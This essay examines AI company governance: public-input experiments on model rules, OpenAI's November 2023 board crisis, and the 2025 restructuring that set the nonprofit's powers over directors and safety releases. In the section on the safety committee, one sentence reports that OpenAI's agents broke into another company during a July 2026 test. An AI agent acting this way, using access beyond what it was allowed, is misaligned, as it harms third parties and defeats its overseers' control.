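OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models, but its account of the grants doesn't mention any rule it changed as a result. One Project's *How to Make AI*, which argues for citizens' assemblies on AI, criticizes the experiments for never becoming binding. OpenAI had not promised that they would, and the grants achieved their stated aim of producing methods and published code.

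Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what the public said. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training could not implement, which left 275.

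To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. For each rule, they estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two probabilities. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and miss the cut-off of 0.723. This method protects a minority from rules it strongly dislikes. It also discards the questions on which the groups disagree, so it could not have settled a conflict like the one between the patients and the people at risk from an epidemic.

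The researchers turned the winning rules into an alternative to Claude's constitution, and trained one model on it and another on the company's version. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public's text put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well at language and mathematics, although human raters scored the other model slightly higher for harmlessness.

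Anthropic adopted very little of the public's text. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which describes the models the company released in March 2024, reports one new principle, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. Most of the others had not changed since May 2023. Outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology helped the company when it replaced the whole document in January 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Their advice may well have improved the text, but consulting experts is closer to guardianship than to a public vote.

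*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an experiment OpenAI conducted with its own rules in August 2025. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Researchers drafted changes to reduce the disagreement, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept.

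LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules to permit political content written for a broad audience. Participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused the first because of the danger of mass manipulation and postponed the second. The refusal may have been wise, since participants had judged each example separately, without considering what would happen if campaigns used the model on millions of voters. Still, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it did not check with the participants that the new wording matched what they meant.

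OpenAI also held a consultation on its charitable work. In April 2025, during the dispute over its restructuring, it convened a commission of five members, including the labor leader Dolores Huerta. In July, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported that it had consulted more than 500 people and 100 organizations, all in the United States. It recommended a binding charter of values, emergency grants for community organizations and a permanent way for communities to see how their advice had changed OpenAI's conduct. Many of those consulted complained that companies tend to ask for advice after making the decision.

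In its published reply, OpenAI's board thanked the commissioners and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any of their recommendations. That month, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, which met part of the request for grants. The commissioners had also proposed giving communities lasting influence over the nonprofit, which was a much bigger demand.

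Both companies have since invited comments on a wider range of subjects. OpenAI received more than 400 responses to a set of economic policy ideas before it closed the inbox, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asked the public for difficult questions about AI and promised to report what it did about them. Such a report would let people check whether their questions led to anything, which most surveys do not. But surveying more people does not give them more power, and one director with a vote has more influence over a company than 81,000 people who describe their hopes.

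None of these programs let members of the public decide whether a company should train or release a model. One Project cites Ireland's citizens' assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion as proof that ordinary people can handle such responsibility. Those assemblies could only make recommendations, and they mattered because Irish voters then decided both questions in referendums. An AI company could promise to follow an assembly's decision about a release, but it would still be choosing which decision to hand over, and it could withdraw the promise unless a legislature made it law.

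## Can a mission board remove the chief executive? OpenAI in November 2023

The views described so far differ on what happens when directors with a legal duty to a mission use their power against the people who run and fund the company. If legal duties make the promise binding, the directors' lawful decision should stand, but if investors' money overrides the promise, they will have to give way even if they had the right to decide. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left.

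Nobody had outvoted them or obtained a court order. Three years later, people still dispute what drove the events (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), even though Elon Musk's lawsuit has brought out many internal documents and put most of the main participants under oath.

### The board and its powers

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, by then chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

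The nonprofit governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the for-profit business. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the board's fundamental responsibility as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter, with no mention of profit.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it did have a say in what its contract called "Major Decisions". According to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, these included mergers and changes to the company's structure. The board did not ask Microsoft before dismissing Altman.

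David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the 2026 trial as a paid expert for Musk on the duties of nonprofit directors. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important tasks, and that they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's own outside review had already found that the directors acted within their discretion in November 2023, so their legal power to remove the chief executive was hardly in dispute.

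McCauley told the court that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure when she joined in 2018, because OpenAI had built it to resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if management kept the board informed, and the directors came to think that Altman did not.

### The complaints about Altman

Sutskever gave his fullest account in October 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, leaving a board of six. The three independent directors needed one more vote for a majority, which Sutskever could provide.

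The independent directors had their own complaints. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied that OpenAI had released it as a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

Toner also testified that Altman had not given the board complete information about the risks of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the seventh day of the *Musk v. Altman* trial. She had learned that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body the two companies had set up to review risky models. She said that in November 2023 OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, without such a review, and that Altman told the directors it did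 not need one.

Altman had a grievance against Toner too. In October 2023, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of the company's safeguards. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it, but a few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

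Before that vote, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo in an email that would disappear after being read. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

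### From Friday to Tuesday

On the evening of Thursday, 16 November, the directors told Murati they wanted her to take over as interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman in a video call at noon Pacific time on Friday, and OpenAI published the news immediately. Murati had phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before.

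The board had voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). It stated publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples. Brockman lost his seat on the board but could keep his job. He resigned that night, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

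On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers created a subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff and prepared the papers for filing on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion, or more than $30 million for each of about 770 employees.

The employees also had money at stake in OpenAI itself. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) reported on the Sunday, citing The Information, that the sale was now in doubt.

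Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the talks took place on Saturday or Sunday, but did not know which side had started them. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

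Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters over the weekend, but on Sunday night the directors refused to reinstate him. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) adds that investors were exploring legal action and that rivals were trying to recruit the researchers. In the letter, as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, the staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever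 also signed and publicly apologized.

After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining board seats. On Monday they were ready to find out whether the staff would carry out their threat to leave, but on Tuesday, 21 November, they settled. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor as chair.

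Altman had proposed those three himself, after discussing candidates by text with Microsoft's executives. Nadella objected to two people because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and he suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. According to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his own suggestions. The board could have done so, but the directors were choosing their successors while Microsoft's offer to hire the entire staff was still open.

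The share sale went ahead. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, from employees and others.

### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about a page.

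WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had hurried, without warning the people who most needed to know, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

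Part of the summary favored the old board. WilmerHale judged that the statement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' reasons, so by its account the complaint about candor was not a pretext. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors.

Altman rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. In response, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

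It is hard to know how far to trust the review. Altman had proposed the directors who commissioned it, and the settlement called for Taylor to handle the inquiry. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had worried that Summers was too unpredictable to be trusted with Altman's future, which suggests that Summers was unlikely to simply side with Altman. But OpenAI never published the full findings, and Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the review produced no written report. If so, there is no full report that outsiders could check the summary against.

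### What the witnesses added

The trial ended on a question of timing, so neither the judge nor the jury made any finding about the dismissal. Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's honesty and OpenAI's used it to attack the board's competence, but the witnesses agreed on many points.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". According to testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), the directors had seen a pattern that concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from senior managers, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

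Murati agreed with much of this. She testified that Altman had told different people opposite things, undermined her and created chaos, and that some of the problems continued after his return. Yet she had wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also said the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

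Altman denied the central charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed the conflict on misunderstandings. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". Nadella said that nobody had ever given him a specific reason for the dismissal, and he called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

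### Did money and staff defeat the board?

One reading is that the structure failed. The directors had every legal power they needed, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in employees who could leave, and Microsoft was willing to hire all of them.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Employees who resign from a start-up usually give up their unvested shares, but Microsoft had budgeted to replace those shares. It also held a license to OpenAI's technology, so researchers who moved could probably have continued similar work. Staying under the old board looked worse, because the share sale might collapse and, if enough colleagues left, the remaining shares might be worth very little.

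Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft only wanted to stabilize OpenAI and keep its people from going to competitors. He may well have meant it, but his offer still put pressure on the directors, because it greatly reduced what the staff might lose by carrying out their threat to resign.

The evidence does not show that the employees signed for the money. Their letter accused the directors of undermining the company and its mission. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the lack of an explanation, or fear of being left behind if their colleagues quit. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, testified that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. He said he changed sides because he feared that OpenAI would be destroyed.

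The signatures cannot show whether employees were protecting the value of their shares. So many of the staff signed (97%) that the 23 who did not are too few to test whether people with more valuable shares were more likely to sign. Signing is also much easier than resigning, and because the directors settled, nobody knows how many employees would have left.

If money and staff decided the outcome, better preparation would not have saved the board. A clearer statement and a well-briefed successor might have gained it a few weeks, but any board would face the same threat if employees owned valuable shares and a rich partner was ready to hire them all. Preventing a repeat would then depend on how a company pays its staff and what it lets its partners do, and very little on how its directors run meetings.

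### Did the board defeat itself?

Almost everyone who has described the process thinks it was poor, including Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal. He said the directors rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters.

Sutskever's memo accused Altman of having lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. He also admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed such a review either, though at the time he had thought he knew. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he could not say whether the directors had spoken to any of them. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had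 since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors were just as unprepared for the reaction. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The board was relying on Murati to hold the company together but gave her less than a day's notice. She was the main source of the evidence against Altman and shared many of the complaints, yet she turned out to want him back. Without her support, the board had little chance of winning over several hundred people who had never seen the memo.

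The directors had reason to act in secret, however. They believed that Altman misled people and was good at getting his way, and a long inquiry would have given him time to organize against them. McCauley testified that after the board removed him, she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say that there had been "an evil coup", which suggests that the directors' fear was reasonable.

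Still, the directors could have prepared much better without telling Altman. They could have found a successor who agreed with the decision, interviewed a few of the witnesses Sutskever had named, and written an explanation to give the staff within the hour. They could have called the investors that afternoon to discuss the share sale. Telling more people would have made a leak more likely, but a leak a few days early would probably have done less damage than their silence did.

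If the board failed because of its process, a better-prepared board should win, or at least lose far fewer people. This is plausible but unproved. Murati's objections to the process are the best evidence for it, since a fuller explanation might have won her over. But she also feared for the company's survival, and no explanation would have made Microsoft withdraw its offer.

### Was the mission at stake?

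November 2023 may instead have been a quarrel about management, in which case nobody has yet tested whether OpenAI's board could put the mission first. WilmerHale's summary supports this reading, and so does Nadella's answer to one of Musk's lawyers, who asked why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

The directors' testimony shows that some of their complaints about Altman concerned safety. Toner complained about missing information on safety risks, and Sutskever's report accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer testified that if this was true, the board could not accept it, even if the model proved safe.

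Directors who meet a few times a year also depend on the chief executive for almost everything they know. If they cannot trust that information, they cannot reliably judge whether the company's AI is safe. A board with a duty to keep AI safe therefore has good reason to replace a chief executive it cannot believe, even if it cannot yet point to an unsafe product. This reasoning makes candor part of the mission and fits the board's original complaint that Altman had hindered its ability to do its job.

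Even so, the directors never asked the staff to choose between the mission and money. Employees who had joined OpenAI for its mission learned only that the board had lost confidence in Altman, whom many of them trusted. The directors did not say that a particular model was dangerous or that he had overruled a safety decision to please investors.

In a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives argued to the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Many employees must have found this outrageous, but it follows from the Charter, under which OpenAI can fulfill its mission by helping others to build AGI. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not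 think she was right in this case.

The short-lived merger talks suggest that Toner was not the only one willing to give up OpenAI's independence. They are not clear evidence of devotion to the mission, though, because Anthropic would have gained control of its main rival. The directors could dismiss their chief executive without consulting anyone, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to merge with a more cautious developer.

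If the mission was not really at issue, we can infer little from these events about how a better-prepared board would fare in a dispute over safety. Employees who believe in the mission would have a reason to side with the board, but they might also oppose it, because delaying a product threatens the value of their shares more directly than a change of chief executive does.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

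More than one of the three readings can be true. The board's mistakes are the best documented part, but it made them at a company where mistakes were unusually damaging, because almost all the staff had somewhere else to work. The claim that the mission had nothing to do with it is the weakest, though a narrower version is sound. The directors did not use their power to stop something profitable on safety grounds, so their defeat does not show that such an attempt would fail.

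Some of the missing evidence already exists. Microsoft's lawyers presumably know what terms it was ready to offer individual OpenAI employees, and when those employees learned of them. If hundreds signed the letter before anyone had promised to match their shares, money mattered less than it appears to have. Messages between staff that weekend would show whether they were asking about the share sale or the board's reasons. WilmerHale's interview notes would show how often the old directors raised safety, and Sutskever's full memo would show how much of it concerned safety.

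The remaining evidence on whether poor preparation was the problem in 2023 would have to come from another board's decision. Suppose directors dismiss a popular chief executive after a proper inquiry, tell the staff why on the same day and have a willing successor in place. If nearly everyone still threatens to leave for a company that will match their shares, poor preparation was not the problem, but if most of them stay, it probably was.

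Directors could also test their power without dismissing anyone, by holding back a finished model that the chief executive wants to sell and explaining the danger to the staff. This would put the mission at issue in a way the dismissal did not. Employees would also have less reason to revolt, since they would keep the leader they know, so success would show only that a board can block a product, not that it can survive removing the person who wants to release it.

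## What did OpenAI's nonprofit keep and lose in the restructuring?

OpenAI's nonprofit still had full legal control of the business after the crisis of November 2023, but about a year later the company proposed to end that control. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the nonprofit kept its power to choose directors and block unsafe releases but lost authority over most other business decisions. It also exchanged an unusual claim on future profits for ordinary shares, which changed how much the public could gain if AI became enormously valuable.

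### From the profit cap to ordinary shares

OpenAI (2024) says that when it created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, it estimated it would need to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. The nonprofit managed the business, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

The nonprofit also reserved AGI for itself. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and that Altman had told Congress AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's investors would receive none of the financial benefits if the company achieved AGI.

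In December 2024 OpenAI gave three reasons for its plan to hand the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC) outside the nonprofit's control. It needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors of such large sums wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. It also did not let the nonprofit easily do more than control the company.

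OpenAI's reason about investors' interests is odd because it treats the purpose of the 2019 structure as a defect. OpenAI had designed the subsidiary so that investors' interests would not compete with the mission. The need for capital was more pressing, since the $6.6 billion investors had already put in would become debt if the caps stayed. The conversion investors wanted might also have given them seats on the board, according to The Fletcher School.

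Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit focused on charity would leave the public benefit corporation too free to become a "normal company". He thought the mission had to govern product decisions too, including prices and safety measures.

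OpenAI withdrew the central part of the plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) credited conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credited the decision more directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

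OpenAI still removed the profit caps. Altman told employees in a letter that the caps had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Competition does make gigantic profits less likely, but a cap that nobody expects to reach costs investors nothing. His argument therefore shows that the caps might not matter, not that they should be removed. The same letter contains a better reason. Altman wrote that serving everyone would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, and investors may refuse complicated terms when a company is raising that much.

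The critics replied within days that control was not enough. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation required it. The attorneys general later obtained such a provision, but it covered only safety and security.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California took until late October 2025 to finish reviewing the restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal. One of her aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. California's Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that safety comes first. OpenAI also promised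 him that it would stay in California.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | A PBC, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | OpenAI Group, a PBC whose directors the Foundation appoints |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; they balance the mission against other interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise they balance |
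| Authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond safety decisions and the power over directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, with no cap |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus rights to more shares |

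### Power over the directors

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N shares. Clause 2 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI makes only the power to appoint them exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

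A shareholder vote to remove a director would have been hard to win when the restructuring closed. The Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined votes, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But if new share issues reduced its stake to 15%, the others would need only about 78% of their votes, and could more easily threaten to remove a director they thought too devoted to the mission.

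Clause 7 gives the Foundation a veto over six kinds of change. For example, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, create new shares that vote on directors, or change the mission, the governance guidelines or the rights attached to the Class N shares. These vetoes protect the Foundation's position, but OpenAI Group can still set prices, sign customers, plan data centers and lobby legislators without approval. If the Foundation disliked those decisions, it would have to replace the directors.

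All this lasts only as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and clause 2 leaves the decision to give them up, "if ever", to the Foundation's own board. Nothing in the memorandum forbids the directors to give them up, but they would have to justify the decision under their duty to the mission, and an attorney general who thought the justification false could sue. The Foundation must also notify California before it consents to a change of control. The notice clause doesn't mention surrendering the Class N shares, but doing so would very probably count as a change of control.

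In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar explain that the Foundation could also sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board, because its Class N shares are separate from that stake. They presented this to future shareholders as a risk, but it mostly helps the mission. The Foundation can spend its fortune on charity without losing control, and issuing new shares cannot dilute its power to appoint directors.

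### Safety and security decisions

The most valuable thing the nonprofit kept is the rule in clause 8 that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security issues. The rule is also in the company's certificate of incorporation, which makes it harder to change than a policy. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' interests, but an OpenAI Group director who delayed a dangerous model would not have to show that she had considered the lost revenue.

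The memorandum never defines "safety and security". If OpenAI Group moved some of its computing power from safety research to paying customers, that could count as a safety decision, in which the directors may consider only the mission, or as a budget decision, in which they must also weigh shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as another example, since a company's choice to oppose a safety law could count as a decision about safety or about costs.

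Clause 8 gives a partial answer, because it covers all actions and decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation board committee that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The committee can therefore bring a disputed matter under the rule by acting on it, if it has the authority to act. OpenAI set out that authority in a board resolution of 15 September 2024. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published the resolution or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

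The rule also leaves directors room to consider more than safety, which is only one part of benefiting all of humanity. A director could argue that releasing a model quickly serves the mission because it would help millions of patients or because the revenue would pay for research. She could not lawfully vote for release to raise the share price, but she might give much the same reasons if that were her motive. An attorney general who doubted her reasons would want records from the time of the decision, and Not For Private Gain has asked the officials to insist on such records for releases and other important safety decisions.

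The Safety and Security Committee has a more concrete power under clause 11, which lets it demand protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Clause 9 also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group to give the committee an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security, in line with its practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had to give California the contract but has not published it either.

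The committee's authority before a model's release is less clear. A model can do damage at that stage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company during a test in July 2026. Clause 9 mentions "model development" as well as deployment, which suggests the committee can also act during training and testing. But the only extreme measure the memorandum names is halting a release. Whether the committee can stop a training run probably depends on the unpublished documents.

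The committee consists of part-time directors who would need expert staff to judge the most advanced models. Clause 13, which has received little attention, requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the employees, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So a committee chair who wanted 20 engineers to check a model's test results would have a good contractual argument for getting them, at least if the Foundation's directors supported him.

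### The Charter, notice and reports

California's memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, and Delaware's announcement also lists using the Charter's principles among the commitments Jennings secured. A lawyer in her office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as renewing the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. But it concedes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in OpenAI Group's certificate, which it is not.

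The critics' reading has more support than California's wording alone provides, because Delaware's officials evidently believed they had obtained more than a web page. Even on that reading, the commitment would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI would have to help a rival only if OpenAI itself judged that the rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to AGI.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before a change of mission. Under clause 19, it must also give this notice before a change of control or any amendment that materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares. The notice must contain every material fact, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation.

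The right to notice does not include a veto, so if Bonta or a successor objected, he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court, possibly within three weeks. The 21-day rule also does not cover every important change. A material change to the committee's authority requires advance notice, but clause 11 does not specify how many days. California need only receive a prompt copy of any amendment to the committee's contract with OpenAI Group.

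The attorneys general also get regular access to OpenAI's leaders. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior staff must be available every quarter. According to Not For Private Gain, this may lead to more supervision than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less. Under the old structure, the officials had wide powers over the whole business but no regular occasion to use them.

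OpenAI Group must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. This is more than Delaware requires of an ordinary PBC, and it benefits the public. But clause 17 does not specify what the report must contain. In his May 2025 letter, Altman described ChatGPT's service to its users as one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfill the mission. On that view, OpenAI could fill the report with user numbers and medical success stories. Not For Private Gain has asked for other information, such as when the committee delayed a release and what OpenAI has done to prepare for the stop-and-assist clause.

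A court in San Francisco decides disputes about the memorandum, which can end only if both sides agree in writing. A future California attorney general could therefore agree to release OpenAI from it without consulting the public or Delaware. Delaware's own conditions would still apply, which is a good reason to have two supervisors.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors at any time, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. When the restructuring closed, the only one who didn't was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers but has no vote. The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by a coalition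 of critics, OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

A director who sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group has a different duty on each. Suppose that, as a member of OpenAI Group's board, she votes to lobby against a safety law because complying would be expensive. If lobbying is not a safety decision, she may lawfully give weight to shareholders. When the Foundation's board then reviews whether OpenAI Group's directors, including her, have served the mission well enough to keep their seats, she must put the mission first.

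OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. Overlap does help keep the Foundation informed, because directors who attend both boards' meetings know what the company is planning. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he kept them poorly informed, and a separate Foundation board could easily have the same problem. But a better solution would be to give every Foundation director the same right to observe that Kolter has, since he receives the information without acquiring a duty to shareholders.

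The memorandum deals with the conflict mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must take an annual course on their duties, taught by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Clause 15 also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's board to be independent of management, but the board itself decides whether a director's other interests could compromise their judgment. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. Only the committee's chair must stay off the company's board, so the memorandum would allow every other member to sit on both boards.

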